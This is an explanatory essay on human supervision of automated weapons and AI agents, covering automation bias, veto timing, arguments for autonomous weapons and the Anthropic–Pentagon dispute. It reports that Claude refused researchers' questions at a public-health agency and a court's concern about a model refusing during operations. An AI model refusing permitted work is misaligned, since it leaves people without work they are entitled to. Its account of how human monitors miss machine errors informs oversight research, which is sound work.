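People who rely on automation tend to check it less, which human-factors researchers call *complacency*. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty participants flew a computer simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

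For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse than the second at detecting the routine's failures. That group included people with a low-reliability routine, so people seem to stop checking a machine when its behaviour never changes, and not only when it works well.

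When participants only had to monitor the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Competing tasks therefore caused much of the problem. A Patriot officer who is also talking to headquarters faces competing tasks, as does a programmer running four agents at once.

Supervisors can miss problems even when monitoring is their only task. In another experiment, people spent 40 minutes in a simulated partly automated car, watching for hazards that the automation might fail to handle. They detected fewer hazards as time passed, and fewer when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress. Traffic hazards are probably harder to spot than a faulty instrument reading, which may explain why these people did worse than the participants who only monitored aircraft systems.

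Too little work bores supervisors, and too much narrows their attention to a few conspicuous things, as Olson explains in *Risks of Cockpit Automation*. In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades after its crew became preoccupied with a burnt-out landing-gear light and did not notice the aircraft gradually descending. Cockpit automation tends to worsen both problems because it removes work during the cruise, when pilots already have little to do, and adds work during departure and arrival, when they have to reprogram it for each change of route or altitude.

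An automated aid can also make people miss things they would have caught without it. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's performance on the same events with and without an aid. The people with an aid missed events that it failed to point out, and the comparison showed that the aid, rather than general carelessness, caused these misses. But people with the aid did modestly better on all the other events.

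Whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people detect 90% of events unaided. With the aid, they detect 95% of the events it points out and 50% of those it misses. The aid then improves detection overall if it misses fewer than one event in nine. A commander who knows only that the aid helps on average cannot tell how well the crew will perform when it fails.

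### Understanding what the machine has got wrong

An attentive supervisor can still believe a wrong label. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads people to follow wrong recommendations and overlook what the machine has not flagged.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States. Respondents decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and some or all of the aircraft's identifying features were obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from either a human analyst or an AI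 algorithm, and could keep or change their answer.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. This understates how readily they deferred, because some recommendations matched the answer they had already given. If right and wrong recommendations were equally common, half of them contradicted the respondent, however good the respondent was at the task. Respondents therefore changed their answer in nearly half of all disagreements, assuming they did so only when the adviser disagreed with them.

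People with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it into one index. After advice from an algorithm, respondents at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Other influences were also small. Among people advised by an algorithm, harder rounds raised the rate at which they changed answers by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points.

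The experiment measured deference, which is not always a mistake. It counted switching from a wrong answer to a right one the same as switching from a right answer to a wrong one. In the practice rounds, the average respondent identified 2.65 of 5 aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so taking advice was often sensible. The fall at the top of the index is also less certain than the rise, because three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1.

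Time pressure probably makes people defer more to automation. A review cited by Olson found that people under time pressure use less information, give more weight to the sources they consider most important, and settle on one strategy. For a missile crew, the most important source is usually the computer's symbol. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues designed an experiment for missile-strike planners around the hypothesis that people under pressure rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. In a trial of a simple decision aid for redirecting the Navy's Tomahawk missiles, more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and there was a potential for automation bias.

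People can also rely too little on a machine. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people responded less to an AI's predictions than they should have, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. A supervisor can therefore overrule the machine when it is right or fail to check it when it is confidently wrong.

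### Acting in time

The best measurements of how long people need to take back control come from research on automated cars. In a driving-simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 drivers take back control of an automated car at motorway speed when the car prompted them. They took from about 2 seconds to almost 26. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading.

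A designer setting a veto window, the time a supervisor has to stop an action, needs to know the whole distribution of these response times. If the window equals the median response time, half of all vetoes will be late. The table gives the share of late vetoes for other windows, assuming that response times follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve stretched towards long delays) with about two thirds of people within a factor of 1.5 of the median.

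| Veto window | Too late, if watching (median 4.5 s) | Too late, if occupied (median 6 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 84% | 96% |
| 5 seconds | 40% | 67% |
| 10 seconds | 2% | 10% |

The distribution is assumed, and the real times had a longer tail. The drivers were also under no time pressure. In experiments with an imminent collision, people take over in roughly 3 seconds on average, but nearly half would miss a 3-second window. Against the faster missile in the earlier example, which left 6 to 7 seconds, a supervisor who reacted like the occupied drivers would be late almost half the time.

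These times are optimistic for a weapon crew because the car alerted the drivers when they had to act. A supervisor with a veto often gets no such alert, because the machine does not detect its own error. In 1995, the crew of an airliner near Cali, Colombia, meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo but entered only "R", and the computer selected a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned almost completely around while descending among mountains. According to Olson, the crew took nearly a minute to realise they were going the wrong way, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

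Taking control can also make things worse if the supervisor does not know what the machine has been doing. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost an engine at high altitude off San Francisco. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, but the displays did not make this obvious. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the force they needed surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered. In experiments on a simulated supervisory task, people with the most highly automated aid also had difficulty when they had to return to manual work.

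Stopping a machine is usually easier than redirecting it. Olson cites a study of pilots in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than flying by hand. Patriot's "all-or-none" automatic mode is also harder to redirect than to stop.

### Approving compared with vetoing

Supervisors often react late, but requiring human approval is safer only if people can tell what they are agreeing to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and every descent contained a conflict. The conflict was either an instruction with incompatible goals or a sound instruction that the aircraft's automation carried out inappropriately.

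The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and so let the machine proceed, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the automation was at fault, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson gives the example of a pilot changing to a parallel runway. The flight computer may delete the altitude limits for the approach, although controllers still expect the pilot to observe them. A pilot who sees the requested runway change and approves it has no reason to look for other changes.

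Pilots who approved an action had time to examine it, but according to Olson and Sarter they lacked good feedback from the system and could not predict what it would do. Longer deadlines would help with only part of this problem. The results first appeared in Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), so the two works are not independent evidence.

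More automation can delay the veto. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which one version of the system automatically loaded air traffic controllers' instructions into the flight computer. Pilots with this version knew less about their aircraft's state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some assumed the autopilot was faulty and tried to diagnose it, though it was working correctly.

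*To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, reports an experiment on management by exception in air traffic control. Working controllers, pilots and dispatchers learned the rules of a proposed system that gave aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and had controllers step in only for exceptions. The title refers to a dilemma faced by any supervisor with a veto, who has little evidence early on that the machine is wrong but may have no time left to act once the evidence is convincing.

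These experiments suggest that people who cannot predict the machine's next action will approve wrong actions when the machine needs their consent, and miss them when it acts unless vetoed. The experiments do not show whether people prevent more errors by approving or by vetoing, because that would require giving the same crews the same errors under both arrangements.

### Which measures help

One proposal is to ask people to make fewer but more important decisions. The strongest support comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The best policy they tested let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with its full prediction, so people spent their effort where it made the most difference. Users also reject coding agents' plans far more often than single commands, which is consistent with the proposal, but that comparison was not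 randomized.

A policy of asking a person only when the machine's confidence is low depends on how well that confidence matches its accuracy. If Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile with high confidence, the same rule would have let it fire without human approval. Fact-checking also allows another attempt after a mistake, while firing a weapon may not. A weapon designer might therefore send a case to a person when an error would do severe harm, even if the machine's confidence is high.

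A second proposal is to plant false cases among the real ones. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch. The 1993 experiment supports the idea indirectly, since people whose automation varied in reliability were better at detecting its failures. Planted errors would add some of that variation to a system whose reliability is constant. But the automation in that experiment really did become less reliable at times, whereas a crew may learn to recognise planted cases, and the test would then overstate how well they catch real errors.

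It also takes many planted cases to estimate a crew's detection rate precisely. If a battery inserts one false track a day and the crew catches 24 of 30 in a month, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. The launchers would have to be disabled during such a test, so it could be run only when no attack was likely, which is when the crew has the most attention to spare.

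The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second crew member is not a reliable remedy.

In three experiments set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found a more hopeful result: people warned about the AI's errors and biases were less likely to adopt those biases in their own decisions. The two findings are compatible because a warning can reduce a bias without preventing it. A warning about a known error is also easier to act on than general advice to be careful. An instructor can give crews something specific to check by showing them how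 a descending aircraft can look like an anti-radiation missile, but can't do this for faults that haven't been discovered yet.

Detection does not improve steadily with experience either. In the 1999 study, pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their aircraft type were the least likely to notice when the automation behaved inappropriately. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to replace it. This is a reason to repeat the training on failures after a year or two, when operators may seem to need it least.

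Evidence is mixed on whether systems should display their uncertainty. Showing people how confident the machine is lets them concentrate on doubtful cases, as in Agarwal and colleagues' policy, but the same experiment showed that people relax when the machine reports high confidence, so the display makes confident errors harder to catch. Pilots who miss unexpected actions may benefit more from a display that shows what the machine is about to do and why. Olson complains that cockpit systems give plenty of feedback on their actions but little on their goals. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system.

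### How far the findings apply to weapon crews and AI agents

Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public on the grounds that relatively junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, and that there is no reason to expect them to decide differently from the public. This is plausible for the tendency to defer to the machine, but not for how often people defer. Survey respondents performed about as well as chance at a task they had just learned, and no lives depended on their answers. A trained operator would have better reasons to disagree with a machine, but a crew trained to trust the system may not act on them.

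Pilots are a closer comparison for missile crews because they are professionals who supervise complex machines and can die from their mistakes. They still missed conflicts, so selection and training alone are unlikely to protect missile crews. An experiment that puts a conflict in every flight also makes errors far more common than they are in service, so operators who see a real failure once in several years will probably be less ready for it than the experiments suggest. The car experiments transfer least well because braking and steering are practised movements, unlike judging a radar track.

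Patriot soldiers do not consider automation bias their main problem. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and had them rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 being the most harmful.

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
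| Failure to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Insufficient understanding of one's own role | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing | 4.8 |
| Losing track of what the system is doing | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Managing settings and controlling fire at the same time | 2.8 |

The low score for automation bias could mean it is rare, or that people who have it do not notice it. The warrant officers who specialise in the system worried about it more than other soldiers did, which favours the second explanation. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that knowing the system better may help people recognise the danger, but they had too few participants to test this. The top score is consistent with the pilot experiments, in which people failed mainly because they could not predict the automation. The team proposed seven training measures but did not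 test whether these improve detection.

Bode and Watts consider strict training necessary but "not a panacea", because the way operators and complex systems interact limits what any operator can do. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether a person supervising several AI-enabled systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time to prevent harm. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Her testimony was expert judgement rather than measurement, but the experiments on pilots support it.

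There is even less evidence on how well people supervise AI agents. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces remains limited. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers measured whether people refuse a single dangerous command, not whether they can follow an agent through hours of work and stop it at the right moment. Unlike a radar track, an agent can explain its actions in fluent language. The explanation might give the supervisor the information that Olson and Sarter's pilots lacked, or it might persuade the supervisor that a harmful action is safe.

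## The reasons given for override modes, and the objections

Supervisors often miss a machine's mistakes, so anyone who builds an override mode needs a reason for taking the risk. Officials, officers and companies have given five reasons, each sound for only some systems.

### People are too slow

In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Pentagon official Emil Michael asks people to imagine that the United States has only 90 seconds to answer a Chinese hypersonic missile. He says a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what they were shooting at, but an autonomous response would be low-risk because it would happen in space, against "something that's trying to get you". He also asks who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep on their base.

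Human approval is sometimes possible with only 90 seconds' warning. The slower anti-ship missile in the earlier example also arrived about 90 seconds after detection, and the operator had 60 seconds to decide. Approval becomes impractical when many missiles arrive together or when the interceptor needs most of that time to reach its target. The argument is strong in those conditions, and even Hawley accepts it.

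Michael's claim that the risk is low depends on what else is nearby. There are few friendly objects in the way in space, but a laser at a military base may have the base's own helicopters and drones flying nearby. Patriot's automatic mode became dangerous when it made the same move from space to busier airspace.

Bruce Jette, then the US Army's acquisition chief, applied the argument to attack. Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that he had ordered an experimental "automated turret", which would detect possible targets, judge whether they were hostile and aim a 50 mm cannon. The side that sees the enemy and shoots first usually wins a tank battle, and Jette thought that handing some human functions to computers might be the only way to be fast enough. The Army planned not to connect the system physically to the trigger, so a person would still have to fire.

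American tanks also carry systems that shoot down incoming rockets. These have to be automatic because a rocket fired from 300 m away, at an assumed 200 m/s, arrives in a second and a half. An attacker who chooses when to strike a bunker or a parked column can usually wait another minute for someone to check the target. He may lose the chance to hit a missile launcher about to drive into a tunnel if he waits, but he isn't defending himself against a missile already in flight.

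Jette's tank battle falls between these cases, because neither crew may have chosen when to fight and the slower one may die. But enemy vehicles almost always have people inside, so a mistaken shot does far more harm than an interceptor wasted on a false target. Under the expected-loss rule, the turret therefore needs a lower error rate than the rocket defence.

Automating the rest of an attack can also make human approval look slower than it is. Oliverio reports that at the congressional hearing in September, Mysyshyn cited Ukraine as a place where AI had cut decisions from hours to minutes. Suppose planning a strike takes three hours, including two minutes for a person's final check. Removing the check saves about 1% of the time. If software cuts the whole process to ten minutes, the same check takes up 20% of it and starts to look like the main obstacle, although the person is no slower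 and the target may be no more urgent.

### Jamming makes approval impossible

General Caine concluded from Ukraine that drones should be able to use computer vision to continue when jamming cuts their links. Critics of full autonomy accept part of this argument. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) calls partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy". Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

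The argument is strongest for a drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot has already chosen. It is much weaker for a drone that picks a new target after losing contact, because nobody has judged that target. It doesn't apply to a weapon whose operator sits beside it or controls it by cable. A Phalanx crew on board the ship, for example, can fire or stop the gun without a radio link.

Jamming also interferes with some signals more than others. An approval is a very short message, and the pilot may not need continuous video to give it. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, live video needs 2 million bits per second, while a link that carries 10,000 bits per second can send a still picture of 160,000 bits in 16 seconds. With the same transmitter power and range of frequencies, the slower link can in principle withstand about 200 times as much jamming, because it carries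 a 200th of the data per second. The pilot could approve or refuse the target from the picture. This would be too slow for a drone already diving at a moving vehicle, but not for one circling an area in search of a target.

Some jammers will block even that link, and an enemy who knows how the drones behave without it can exploit that behavior. If the drones abort their attack, jamming protects the enemy's forces. If they choose their own targets, the enemy can jam them over a place where decoys or civilians are likely to attract them.

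### Adversaries will remove their humans

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top acquisition official under President Obama, suggested that if adversaries removed slow-thinking humans from the control systems of their weapons, the United States might have to do the same. Michael makes a similar argument about China, which could give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who opposes such weapons, responded to Jette's project in an email to Breaking Defense. "You can justify anything by saying 'What if our enemy does it first?'" he wrote. In his view, the possibility that an enemy will act first doesn't relieve a government of its duty to pursue diplomacy instead of an arms race.

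A simple game shows how both sides of the argument could be partly right. The table gives invented losses for two rival countries, with country A's loss first. A country that removes human approval gains an advantage if its rival keeps it. If both countries remove it, the advantages cancel out, and both have more accidents and less time to stop a fight.

| | B keeps human approval | B removes it |
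|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 10, 10 | 30, 5 |
| A removes it | 5, 30 | 20, 20 |

A loses less by removing human approval whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore remove it and lose 20 each, when they would have lost 10 each if both had kept it. Kendall's argument is correct for each country separately, but both are worse off when both follow it.

The result depends on how much a country loses by keeping human approval when its rival does not. If that loss is 15 instead of 30, A does better to keep approval even after B has removed it, because A would lose 20 by removing it too. Nobody has measured this loss in combat between two advanced militaries. It is probably large in a fight between missile defences and much smaller in a campaign of planned strikes.

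An agreement to keep human approval would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. Each country may therefore assume that the other's drones don't wait. Under Kendall's version, a country can at least build and test an autonomous mode and leave it switched off until a rival uses one, though the rival can't see that it is off either.

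### Flash wars and trading halts

Two countries with autonomous weapons could also start fighting by accident. Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018). In a crisis, one side's system might misread a movement or fire a warning shot. The two systems would then respond to each other as programmed, and the fighting could grow faster than either government could understand it. This could happen without a malfunction, because the danger comes from how the two systems' rules interact. Neither side can test that interaction beforehand without knowing the other's rules.

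Scharre compares this to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. Investigators from the two US market regulators traced it to a fund company selling 75,000 futures contracts, which tracked an index of share prices and were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster.

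The Chicago exchange's computers then automatically halted trading in these futures for five seconds. The halt broke the cycle because nobody could sell during it and buyers had time to return. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and regulators extended automatic halts to individual shares.

Some trading firms' systems had also paused on their own during the crash, which worsened it by leaving fewer buyers. A halt worked when it applied to everyone at once. An exchange can impose such a halt because every trade passes through its computers and its members have accepted its rules.

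Two enemies have no such referee. A country that stops firing while the other continues may lose its ships, so neither wants to stop first. Neither will reveal the rules its weapons follow, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. A hotline may help leaders end the fighting, but they need minutes to find out what has happened and agree on a ceasefire. Each country can still limit its own systems, for example by requiring human approval after a certain number of shots. This could stop an exchange of fire that began by mistake, but an enemy who learned the number would know when the defence would pause.

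No flash war has happened, and the comparison with the stock market has limits. Traders' computers can repeat a transaction thousands of times a second at almost no cost, while weapons have to travel to their targets and can run out of ammunition. If opposing forces are far apart, people would probably have time to intervene. The danger is greater when armed drones or warships are already within range of each other, or when both sides are attacking computer networks.

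### People review badly anyway

Jette argued that soldiers under extreme stress "may make more mistakes than robots", provided he set the robots' parameters correctly. Anthropic makes the same argument for software. Its study supports this, since paid testers refused far fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer blocked.

That result compares the reviewer with people working under one particular arrangement. People may stop reading approval requests if a program sends them many trivial ones. Users' greater willingness to reject a coding agent's plans is consistent with this explanation. Poor review is therefore as much a reason to ask fewer and better questions as to stop asking. Anthropic's study did not test a version with fewer prompts, so it doesn't show which option is better.

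Jette's proviso matters more for weapons. Removing the crew's approval would not have corrected the computer's overly broad criteria in the Tornado case. Poor human review justifies automation only if the machine's error rate is known and low enough. Testers can establish that much more easily for routine commands than for combat.

Automation can also improve human review without replacing it. After a strike killed an estimated 120 children at a school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, several targeting experts hoped that more AI might help prevent such mistakes, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Software could, for example, compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything unusual for a person to examine, giving that person information the original target list lacked.

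The argument is strongest where approval has become a formality. Witnesses at the September hearing warned that AI can shape the decisions leading to a strike while one person remains formally responsible for the final one. If that person lacks the time or information to disagree, removing the approval step might at least make clear that responsibility lies with the designers and the commander who sent the weapon. But a commander who admits that the approval step is useless also has to defend the weapon as autonomous.

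### Approval costs too much work

Users of coding agents make this complaint most often, and it can be tested with simple arithmetic. Suppose that reading a permission prompt takes 5 seconds, that a dangerous command would destroy a day's work (8 hours), and that the user refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands, the rate in Anthropic's study. The prompt then saves more time than it takes only if at least one command in about 780 is dangerous. Users are right that prompts waste time on commands that are much less likely to be dangerous. But if a mistake would destroy a company's customer records, the prompt is worthwhile even when dangerous commands are much rarer.

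The same calculation favours keeping human approval for most planned attacks, because using ten seconds of an officer's time does far less harm than wrongly bombing a house. Human approval is harder to keep with large numbers of weapons. If 200 drones each need a ten-second approval, one person needs 33 minutes to go through them, and ten people need more than 3 minutes.

Jette's answer was to let one person approve several targets at once. In his example, the turret proposes five targets in a certain order, the person approves the list, and the gun fires at those five and no others. This saves work without giving up much control if the person really looks at a picture of each target. He also suggested that an officer might look at images from a drone and clear a whole platoon of robots to fire on a group of targets. Russell objected that the algorithm would then recognise the targets and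 decide to fire, and that fully autonomous tanks would be a short step away. The two versions differ in whether the person giving approval has seen every target that may be fired on, and an approval screen can be designed to require the person to view each one.

Removing people from a weapon can also move their work elsewhere. Tank crews spend far more time on maintenance than on firing. Jette's turret might replace three of a tank's four crew members, and he admitted the Army had asked who would then maintain the tank.

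Organisations can also shorten approvals by removing duplicated work. ExecutiveGov describes a September 2026 memorandum on anti-drone equipment in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to reuse earlier safety reviews and to treat delay itself as a risk. The memorandum covers approval to supply the equipment and doesn't change the rules for using it. It also requires a signed explanation for every rejection, which makes delays easier to trace, but an official short of time may find it easier to approve.

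### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

The arguments about speed and adversaries both appear in the revised joint targeting doctrine, the US armed forces' official procedures for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. It isn't classified, but the public can read only the 2018 edition, so the details here come from Bloomberg's report in June.

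A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It predicts a move to supervised autonomy, meaning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that need clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use.

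A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. The official did not explain which decisions count as critical. Phalanx in automatic mode also finds its own targets and fires at them, so the statement can be true of all American weapons only if "AI" excludes older automation.

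US policy does not require a human in the loop. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person's decision to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously can meet this requirement. The Pentagon has orders to revise the directive.

Speed is a weaker reason in this doctrine than in missile defence, because much of targeting involves planned strikes that the attacker can postpone. The chapter's wording, at least as Bloomberg quotes it, does not distinguish these strikes from attacks on targets that will soon disappear or from defence against incoming missiles. A commander who wanted to automate a planned strike could therefore cite the need for speed even if the strike could wait.

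### Whether a person should decide on killing

All five arguments rest on the premise that the arrangement with better results is the better one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, describes them as "morally repugnant". One reason for this view is that killing someone requires a judgement about that person's life by somebody who understands what death means and can be held responsible. A machine that matches a picture to a description makes no such judgement, even if the match is correct.

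One reply to the moral objection is that most automatic defences fire at objects rather than people. When Phalanx destroys an anti-ship missile or a tank's defences stop a rocket, nobody is inside the target, and the machine protects people who would otherwise die. The objection hardly applies to these cases, but it applies fully to Jette's turret, whose targets almost always contain people, and to a drone that searches for soldiers.

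Firing only at objects and not at people is harder in use than in design, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed. Someone who accepts automatic fire at objects has to accept some risk that the system will mistake people for objects and kill them. The size of that risk depends on who else is in the area.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can also reply that if a machine kills fewer innocent people, insisting on a human decision means more of them die. The two sides then disagree about whether the wrong lies in the result or in how the decision was made. Adm. Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, seems to take the first view. He told a conference that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reports. A sufficiently accurate weapon would meet that condition.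 Someone who thinks that a person must judge each killing would still object to it, but would also object to an operator who approves targets without looking at them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons on practical grounds. Amodei concedes that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but he argues that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable, but he says the Pentagon did not accept.

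Anthropic's military contracts had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but told its representatives that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

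The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or conducting mass surveillance of Americans. It objected to a company setting the terms. Michael said he had given Anthropic a series of scenarios, including the hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and that the company had offered an exception for each. He rejected this approach because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic complained that legal wording in the Pentagon's proposed compromise would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will", Fortune (2026) reports.

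The two sides give different accounts of the missile exchange. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates it to early December 2025. People familiar with the administration told him that Amodei was asked whether Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a defence official who described a similar answer about an intercontinental missile, at a meeting in January. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

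Michael's own recollection that Anthropic offered an exception for the missile suggests that missile defence was not the real obstacle. The two sides disagreed about who should decide on future uses. The Pentagon wanted, in effect, advance permission for every lawful use, including those nobody had thought of yet, while Anthropic wanted to consider each new use as it came up. "Lawful" was also a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because US policy already permits them after review and the government can change that policy on its own.

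Neither side's position was likely to affect a weapon already in use. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. The restriction was only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used its model or remotely block a forbidden use. The model might still refuse a task because of its training, which later mattered in court.

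Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on national security systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government's views, and noted that officials had kept seeking a contract with a company they portrayed as a saboteur. But on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it reasonable to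 fear deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Unlike the dissenting judge, the majority did not think the law required hostile intent by the company.

The evidence of refusals was weak. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public-health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the national-security version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Still, the majority shares the government's fear that a model will stop working when soldiers depend on it, while Anthropic fears that an autonomous weapon will kill the wrong people.

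Neither court decided whether fully autonomous weapons are safe or wise. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

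The Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems, and it has other suppliers. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" terms. Anthropic's refusal has therefore kept its own model out of such weapons, but it has not prevented the Pentagon from building them with other companies' models.

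## Who may authorise the switch, and with what limits

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted that the government, not a supplier, should set the limits on its weapons. The Pentagon's main rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which prescribes a procedure that a weapon has to pass before the armed forces may use it. Michael Horowitz, who headed the responsible Pentagon office in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

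### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

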